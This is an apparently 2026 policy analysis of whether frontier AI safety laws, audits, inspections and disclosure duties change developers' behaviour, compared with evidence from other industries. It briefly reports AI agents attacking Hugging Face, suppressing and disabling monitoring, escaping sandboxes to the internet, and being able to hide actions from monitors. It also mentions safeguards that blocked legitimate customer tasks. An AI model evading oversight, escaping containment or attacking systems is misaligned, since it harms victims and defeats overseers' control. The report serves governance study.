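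The figure of 80 incidents could be too low even if OpenAI reported every case it found, because a company may not detect every incident. The testing organisation METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or simply instruct the models to behave, Johnson reported. In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

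Victims can provide an independent check. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and had its own records of it. A regulator could request records from organisations that have suffered similar break-ins and look for incidents missing from the developer's list. This works only when an agent leaves the company's network and someone notices.

Relying on disclosure may also discourage companies from disclosing. California based much of its case on OpenAI's own reports, so if the suit succeeds, other companies' lawyers may advise them to say as little as OpenAI allegedly did in response to the subpoenas. Regulators can counter this by demanding the same information from every developer, as the Commission seems to have begun doing with its letters to more than 30 companies.

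### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor can examine records that a regulator has never seen. But under Illinois's audit rules, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the limits on fees and financial ties don't stop the developer from switching auditors the following year.

In a hypothetical example, an audit firm expects a client to pay it $2 million a year for five more years, or $10 million in total. The firm finds that the client tested its model for three days instead of the promised two weeks. If reporting this raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, the firm gives up $5 million in expected fees by reporting it.

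Now suppose that an auditor caught hiding a breach loses its licence and all five clients, together worth $50 million. With a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $2.5 million, and the auditor still makes more money by going easy on the client. Once the chance exceeds 10%, honesty is more profitable. If the state repeated one audit in eight and reliably spotted the lenient ones, the chance would be 12.5%. Checking the auditors could therefore cost far less than auditing every company directly.

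California's SB 813 could support this kind of check, because it lets the state decide when a verification organisation loses its recognition. But few companies build frontier models, so an auditor that loses one client may struggle to find another. Each client's goodwill therefore matters more to the auditor than it would in ordinary accounting. The state could instead assign auditors, and a field experiment in another industry has tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they check.

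Unpaid evaluators face a milder version of the same problem. METR and Redwood Research weren't paid to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but they could do so only because OpenAI gave them access. An evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports may not be invited back unless the law gives it a right of access.

### What employees can add

An employee can tell investigators which records to ask for. A company that receives a subpoena for all documents about security incidents may hand over a few dozen redacted messages, and the attorney general can't easily tell what is missing. An engineer who remembers a particular report from May can name it, and the company would then have to produce it or explain why it won't.

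When Bonta's office announced the suit, it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. It has also accused OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, though no court has tested that accusation. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual anonymized summary of whistleblowers' reports, which should show whether employees are using the law.

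The AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But most frontier developers have their main research teams in the US, and EU law may do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fires them for reporting a breach.

Employees can only report what they understand. Two OpenAI teams saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, but each may have had nothing it would have recognised as a breach. An inspector or auditor with access to both teams' records would have had a better chance of connecting the signs.

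## Have the duties changed how models are released?

Legal duties can change what a company does before anyone pays a fine, but so far they seem to have had more effect on what developers write about their models than on when they release them. OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models and training runs in 2026, but they cited safety concerns and their own rules, not the law.

A duty has an effect when it leads a company to do something it otherwise wouldn't have done, such as testing for longer, publishing a fuller report, adding a safeguard, limiting who can use a model, or delaying or dropping a release. If a developer already plans to test its model for two weeks, a law requiring two weeks doesn't lengthen that test, although it may stop the developer from shortening the next one.

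Any effect of these duties is most likely to appear in the documents companies publish. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and reports, but it requires them to delay a release only if their own framework does. The EU's Code goes further by requiring signatories to hold back a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring this requirement until August 2026.

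### Reports on new models

In 2025, some developers published model documentation late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July but didn't publish a model card until August.

Under SB 53, a late report on a model above the compute threshold is a violation. Outside estimates put Grok 3 above that threshold, so Grok 4 probably was too, and xAI couldn't legally repeat its delay in reporting on Grok 4 today. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 with less compute than the threshold, the Act wouldn't require a report on a similar model now. But developers can no longer decide for themselves which models count as frontier models.

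OpenAI's recent conduct fits the new duty but is weak evidence of a change. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex publicly soon enough for the Midas Project to make its complaint within days of the release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it promised to publish a system card for its next flagship model, Astra, at launch. But it published system cards for most of its major models before any law required them, so a minor model like GPT-4.1, or a company with a poorer record, such as xAI, would be a better test.

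A report can also be published on time and contain little useful information. thezvi values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have published, partly because they reveal things that embarrass the companies. He doubts that a legal requirement would make an unwilling company as candid, and names xAI and Meta as companies that could game one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements helps prevent false reports but does much less to prevent vague ones.

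### Frameworks written for the law

Many safety frameworks are older than the laws that now require them. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by late 2025, over half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Some of these companies were keeping the promise they made in Seoul in May 2024, and others may have been preparing for rules they expected.

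The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how several developers also added sections to their frameworks in 2025 on harmful manipulation, on models that act against their developers' intentions, and on models that copy themselves. If a law prompted the sections on manipulation, it was probably the EU's, since the Code covers that risk and SB 53 doesn't. Companies still differed widely in how often they tested, how much safety margin they left, and whether they promised to delete a dangerous model's weights or only to pause its development.

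The clearest effect of the laws is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with them. It serves as OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. It uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage as examples of severe harm, and it covers the Code's four risks. The table compares some of OpenAI's promises in it with the rules.

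| Topic | What the rules require | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | EU Code: the company doesn't go ahead | Not to deploy the model unless extra safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Manipulation | EU Code: measurable risk levels | No levels yet; its approach is "exploratory" |
| Outside evaluators | EU Code: required, with two exceptions. California: the company describes its approach | It "may" seek input from outside experts |
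| Internal use | California: the framework covers the risk that a model gets around oversight | To cover this risk "in some cases" |
| Unreleased weights | Both: the company protects them | Encryption, constant monitoring and controls on access |
| Changes to the framework | California: the company publishes and justifies them within 30 days | The same |

In its public document, OpenAI promises less on manipulation and outside evaluators than the Code requires. That document is a summary, so the full version OpenAI sends to the AI Office may be stricter.

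OpenAI also says that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that it normally limits their outside connections. If that promise was in force in July, California could ask whether the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack complied with it. But the document is undated, and "restricted" egress could still include access to the internal software service that the agents exploited.

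OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework separate from its governance framework, and says the older document sometimes goes beyond the law. It could therefore argue that California can enforce only the promises in the governance framework. Anthropic also has two documents, and thezvi complains that it wrote one for SB 53 and kept another "for real".

Keeping two documents has some value, because a company worried about penalties can leave its precise promises where employees and critics can refer to them, instead of deleting them. But the stricter promises may then be no more enforceable than they were before the law, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply if the company lied about whether it was following them.

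Regular public scoring could show whether frameworks improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that careful assessments would help regulators see whether companies meet the legal requirements and where new rules might be needed. Assessors would have to use the same criteria each year and score the documents a company writes for the law separately from its voluntary ones. Even then, a company could raise its score by writing a better framework without changing how it tests its models. Ziosi notes that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be under SB 53.

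### What companies held back in 2026

The table lists the main cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic delayed or limited something for safety reasons.

| Company | What it held back | Dates and length | Stated reason | Rule cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June | Its mission | None reported |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | 7 August to about 1 September | Astra's possible hacking ability | Its own framework |
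| OpenAI | Training of models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | None |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security standards | None |
| OpenAI | Astra's advanced cyber features | From launch, for all but selected users | Risk of misuse | Its own framework |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | None reported |
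| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, with no end date | Unauthorised behaviour | None reported |
| Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of weights and better alignment | None; described as voluntary |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Announced 30 November, with no end date | Safeguards need to keep up | None; described as voluntary |

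A written rule delayed OpenAI's Astra model. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level. It slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

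OpenAI wrote that rule itself, but SB 53 may have made it harder to ignore. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same description for its highest tier of cyber risk. If OpenAI had released Astra in early August without extra safeguards, California could have argued that the company had broken its framework. OpenAI hasn't said whether this possibility affected its decision.

On 1 September OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release but at first limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards could also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

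OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave both models hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they compare two different models. Measuring what the delay achieved would require comparing Astra before and after the extra work.

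The training pauses affected how OpenAI works as well as when it releases models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It hadn't previously monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Now, if an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

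The company estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and said that securing its systems had come at "great cost". These measures are a bigger change than a new policy document, but they followed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI described its new approach as going beyond its existing framework.

OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet in September. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents test its improved defences, and some escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. It fixed the weaknesses they found before resuming training. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, said in October that they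 hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back a release for safety reasons, at least for a time. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence in an agent, so OpenAI was holding back a useful product.

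Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security work when it delayed its next AI model in November. Mathur also reported that the company had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

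Neither company stopped releasing models altogether. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The delayed training run would have affected Anthropic's later products, not the ones it was already selling. The blog's complaint applies less well to Mythos, because the post also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

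### Why the companies didn't cite the law

The companies had reasons not to mention a legal duty even if one influenced them. A company gets more credit for being careful by choice than for obeying the law. It may also not want to admit that the law required something it hadn't been doing.

OpenAI's silence about the law is weak evidence that the law had no influence, because the company had particular reason to be careful about what it said. When it announced its training pause on 18 August, 15 state attorneys general had already told it to preserve evidence of the Hugging Face attack. Saying that the EU's Code required the pause would have come close to admitting that its tests in July had fallen short of the Code.

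The timing doesn't show why OpenAI slowed work on Astra either. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August, five days before the slowdown, but OpenAI had disclosed its role in the attack less than two weeks before that. The company might have been worried about fines or about another attack.

The Mythos hold is different, because Anthropic began it five months before the attack on Hugging Face. That was a month after SB 53 took effect, so the law could have played a part. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind that same month, and a stronger sense of legal duty doesn't explain both decisions well. Amodei says Anthropic's mission was the reason for choices that reduced its revenue or its lead, and he calls its more recent steps "voluntary and unilateral".

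### Incidents, public pressure and share sales

The simplest explanation for most of the holds after July is that companies were responding to incidents. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra had made its safety work more urgent. The September pause began after a research model reached the internet. But Amodei said no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's November delay.

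Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later, Anthropic delayed its own training without reporting a new incident. Pressure on the company had grown in the meantime. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and a few days later more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day it listed its shares, according to Nolan.

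Governments also applied pressure without using legal power. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, Tech.eu reported. Beaumont noted that OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 Astra delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. If OpenAI expected hard questions there, it had good reason to show restraint, but its safety concerns may still have been real.

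Anthropic's share sale could have encouraged it either to release more models or to be more cautious, because a company about to list its shares wants to report fast growth but also to avoid an embarrassing incident. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October about a training delay of more than a month, which it said could slow its progress compared with competitors. The public announcement on 30 November therefore doesn't mean that the company waited until it had sold its shares to make the decision.

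Investors don't seem to have considered the delay very costly, but the rise in the share price that day is weak evidence of that. Tech Trenches explains that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. That demand would have pushed the price up whatever Anthropic had announced.

The filing shows how a legal duty can make a training delay public. The risk of an investor lawsuit gives outsiders some reason to believe that Anthropic moved its training date, but the frontier safety laws impose no equivalent duty to disclose a delayed training run.

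### Late launches in Europe and China

Companies have often launched AI products later in the EU than in the US, but the best-known delays had little to do with the AI Act's safety duties.

| Product | Held back in the EU | Main legal issue | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | June 2023 | Data protection | July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | June 2024 | Data protection | March 2025 |
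| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | June 2024 | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Spring 2025 |

All three products arrived before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns about Google's and Meta's plans. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology companies to make their products work with those of competitors. Apple was in a dispute with the EU over that law, so its explanation isn't neutral evidence of how much delay the law required.

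If the AI Act's safety duties delayed a release, the model would be above the EU's threshold, and the developer would need to cite something like an unfinished risk assessment. Paperwork alone shouldn't delay a launch for long, since the AI Office may accept a full Model Report up to 15 business days late.

Comparing launch dates in Europe and America could also miss a real effect. A developer that wants to sell the same model everywhere may finish the EU's risk assessment before it releases the model anywhere. If the assessment delays the release by three weeks, customers in Paris and New York both wait three weeks longer, but their launch dates are still the same.

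The cause of a delay is easier to identify in China, because a public chatbot can't launch until the regulator accepts its filing. Baidu introduced its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the authorities cleared a first group of chatbots. The regulator didn't cause all of the five-month delay, since Baidu was still improving the product and the rules took effect only in August. The approval also mainly concerned what the chatbot might say, so such a delay gives little evidence about how a check for catastrophic risk would affect releases.

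### Does risk move inside the company?

A company that delays releasing a model can still use it internally. The delay protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model could still escape, sabotage research or help to build a more dangerous successor. If a law made releases burdensome but did not regulate internal use, a developer would have a reason to keep its strongest models internal for longer.

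SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report has this weakness, but a developer can't avoid the duty by releasing the model only to a few business partners. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A report would be due when partners start using the model in their own work, but not when outside testers examine it.

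For internal use, the Act relies on the framework and on confidential summaries of any risk assessments. This leaves companies a lot of discretion. OpenAI, for example, promises to cover internal use "in some cases". A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

The holds of 2026 restricted companies' internal use of models, so they don't show a simple shift from release to internal use. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use as well as training. Anthropic's changes have delayed internal launches as well as commercial ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the companies had only wanted to avoid the duties that come with a release, they would not have needed to restrict their own use.

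Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the use of AI systems to build their successors. Tech Trenches notes that work on safety, alignment and security is exempt, and that Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A project to make a model better at finding software flaws, for example, could serve both security and capability. Outside evaluators could check how Anthropic classifies such work if they had access to it. thezvi says the AI companies haven't yet given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

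Giving outside reviewers access matters partly because they can find problems that customers would never notice. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents working inside the company could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reported.

### Separating the law from everything else

To estimate a law's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. One way to estimate that is to compare models that the law covers with similar models that it doesn't. Suppose they measured how long after each model's release its safety report appeared. The figures below are invented.

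| | Average delay in 2025 | Average delay in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models above the threshold** | 20 days | 4 days | 16 days shorter |
| **Models below the threshold** | 20 days | 14 days | 6 days shorter |

Reports on models outside the law also came 6 days faster, perhaps because customers had begun to expect them. If reports on covered models would have sped up by the same amount without the law, the law accounts for the other 10 days of their improvement. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

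This comparison would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because so few models are known to exceed the US threshold. If the covered group had four models in 2026 and one report came out 40 days later than it otherwise would have, the average would rise by 10 days, erasing the whole effect. The comparison also assumes that only the law affected the two groups differently, but the incidents of 2026 drew most attention to the largest developers, which SB 53 covers most fully.

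Counting holds is even less reliable, because outsiders learn about only some of them. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the same newspaper asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If a developer drops a risky model privately, there is no public record. There may have been unannounced holds in 2025, and part of the apparent increase in 2026 may come from companies talking about holds more.

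Even an announced delay in training can be hard to confirm. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen its original training schedule. The company alone will also decide when it is ready to start. An embedded evaluator could check the schedule, the computing records and any internal messages about the delay.

Court cases may produce better evidence of why companies acted as they did. If California's suit against OpenAI proceeds, the state can ask for internal messages about the August and September pauses. These would suggest that the law influenced managers if they discussed possible penalties, and that it didn't if they mentioned only the attack. Illinois's audit requirement will provide a clearer test when it begins in January 2028, because the date is fixed in advance and none of the three state laws requires an audit before then.

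## What did similar duties do in other industries?

Other industries have had inspections, audits, public disclosure and incident notices for much longer than AI has. Researchers have compared businesses or places that faced one of these duties with others that didn't.

### Surprise inspections of workplaces

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which makes the inspections' effect easier to measure. Inspectors usually visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so comparing injuries before and after those visits would overstate the inspections' effect.

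Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't chosen. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are rough. If the paper's ranges use a logarithmic scale, as they appear to, the reductions could be anywhere from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs.

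The inspected firms didn't lose jobs or close more often. Levine (2012) told Congress that 4.4% of them had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others. The evidence on sales is weaker, because the data fit anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

The study's evidence is slightly weaker than its title suggests. The agency picked firms at random, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to find similar firms for comparison themselves. For that reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study rates its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) supports the finding. It examined a federal programme that allocated some inspections at random, and found that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years.

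These results make it plausible that inspections would change how AI developers behave, since a visit improved safety even at firms that already had to follow the rules. But an inspector at an AI company would have few rules as easy to check as a workplace rule that saws must have guards. The economic result is also a poor guide to AI companies, because the firms in California had 34 employees on average and weren't racing to release a product.

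Levine and colleagues counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep better logs, which makes injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large US factories more than doubled after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. If reports of AI incidents double after New York's law takes effect, the reason may likewise be only that companies have started recording them.

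### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who measure the pollution and report it to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

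The safeguards didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had a new one with four parts:

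- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The engineers also made surprise checks at some plants under the old system. The table shows how many particle readings from boiler chimneys fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

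| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Engineers' readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **New system** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut such false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement.

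Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the large differences between plants. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because they gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

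The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence here for changing who picks and pays AI auditors, a choice that Illinois leaves to the developer. It also suggests that Illinois's rules against financial ties may not be enough, since Gujarat's formal safeguards failed. But the researchers tested all four changes together, so they couldn't measure each one's effect. A state that assigned auditors at random but never checked their work might get much less improvement. The audits also needed a regulator that acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten.

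Checking an AI auditor would be harder. Engineers in Gujarat could return within a couple of weeks, use the same instruments and compare the readings. A second AI auditor could similarly check access logs to see whether a company kept a promise of two weeks' testing. But two auditors could honestly disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law.

The experiment influenced policy. Gujarat's regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

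### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade, such as A or B, on a card for the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the results at the door. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, studied inspections, tax records and hospital admissions and reported three effects:

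- Hygiene scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The third result, the fall in illness, mattered most because inspectors might have become more generous once their scores affected a restaurant's income. If fewer people fell ill, the kitchens must really have been cleaner. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that supporters cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

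Ho and colleagues then showed that the health result was unreliable. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades were introduced. Illness fell as the outbreak faded. The original method produced the same "effect" in other southern counties, though none of them had changed their grading. The effect disappeared when they corrected the statistical model. They didn't re-examine the results on scores and revenue.

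Jin and Leslie (2019) replied to that paper, defending their conclusion but accepting part of the criticism. Illness in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. Because the other southern counties shared the outbreak, they are the fairer comparison unless the grades also improved restaurants outside Los Angeles. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the grades improved health.

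Even if the grades did make restaurants cleaner, it would be harder to make AI safer through transparency reports. A diner can avoid getting sick by reading one letter at the door, while a business choosing an AI model would have to read a long technical document, mostly to protect strangers. Disclosure about AI probably works less through customers than through regulators, journalists and employees who compare what a company promised with what it did.

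A simple safety grade for AI models would be easier to use, but companies might aim for the grade instead of safety. Leslie similarly said that grading American health insurers might lead them to change their behaviour to suit imperfect criteria (Stanford GSB, 2005). Restaurant grading has also had trouble with consistency. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found problems in how officials designed and ran the schemes.

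### Letters about stolen data

In 2003, California began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen, and most other states followed. These laws could reduce identity theft because people who are notified can watch or close their accounts, and because companies may protect data better to avoid having to notify people.

US states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used this variation to compare changes in identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission in states with and without a law. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

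That is a small effect. According to the paper, breaches caused up to 35% of known identity theft cases, so a 6.1% reduction in those would be at most about 2% of the total. An earlier version of the paper also put the reduction at about 2%, according to *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (2009). In 2008 the researchers had found no statistically significant effect. *Please read more carefully*, a blog post from the time, rightly objected to a headline saying that the laws didn't work, since the data may have been too poor to show an effect.

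The measure may understate the law's effect, because a person who gets a letter may check their bank account, discover an old theft and report it.

Notification has already proved useful for break-ins by AI agents, where the victim can still change passwords or shut out the intruder. But the US frontier safety laws send reports to state officials, not straight to the people at risk as notification letters do. A notice also comes too late for anyone killed in an AI-assisted attack, so in those cases the duty can help only by making companies more careful beforehand or by warning other possible victims.

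Breach laws and AI incident rules also both miss incidents that companies fail to detect. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) notes that organisations with weak security may never detect a breach, and that officials may need to supervise companies to make sure they comply.

### When the harm is too rare to count

All four studies counted events that happen often. In the federal inspection programme, the 9% reduction meant 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection, which implies that a typical workplace would otherwise have had about 27 in five years. By contrast, no publicly known AI incident has met California's definition of a catastrophe.

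Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a good law would halve it. Ten years then pass without one.

| | Yearly risk | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| **The law does nothing** | 2% | 82% |
| **The law halves the risk** | 1% | 90% |

Ten years without a catastrophe are likely whether or not the law works, so they are very weak evidence that it does. Someone who began by thinking the law was equally likely to work or to do nothing should be about 53% confident that it works after ten such years, and still only about 62% confident after 50. A catastrophe in the first year wouldn't prove that the law had failed.

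The restaurant dispute shows that this problem can arise even with much more common harms. In an earlier working paper, Ho and colleagues explained that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for food-borne illness, so even careful studies can miss a substantial effect, and a badly timed outbreak can make an effect appear where there is none.

Instead of catastrophes, researchers can count more frequent events, such as AI agents escaping containment or safeguards failing in tests. The Gujarat study similarly measured pollution rather than the illness it causes. Other research had already linked pollution to illness, but nobody has comparable evidence on how strongly minor AI escapes predict a catastrophe. A company might therefore prevent dozens of minor escapes without reducing the largest danger.

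Regulators therefore have to judge the worst AI risks before they cause harm, rather than rely on trial and error. Aviation regulators do this when they examine a new aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. To save its staff time, the FAA lets employees paid by the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf.

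In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 jet that used less fuel. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX. The new plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

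The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the fullest US investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. It found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's staff under pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave the company a reason to play down the plane's new features, including MCAS.

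In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did checks for the FAA reported potential undue pressure. Some of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing that never reached the FAA.

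The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful in 2016. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they hadn't known. Knowledge was split in much the same way at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

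The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking it were adequate. AI regulators could also know too little to make independent judgments if they only read what developers send them. The change to MCAS also shows the risk of relying on old tests, which applies to AI because developers often give a model new tools or abilities after assessing it.

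After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, airlines couldn't fly the plane in the US for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than California can fine an AI company. The prospect of such losses didn't prevent the crashes, probably because managers under pressure didn't believe the plane was dangerous. A larger penalty does little to deter a company that wrongly thinks its product is safe. An outsider who sees the test results and has no stake in the schedule might correct that mistake.

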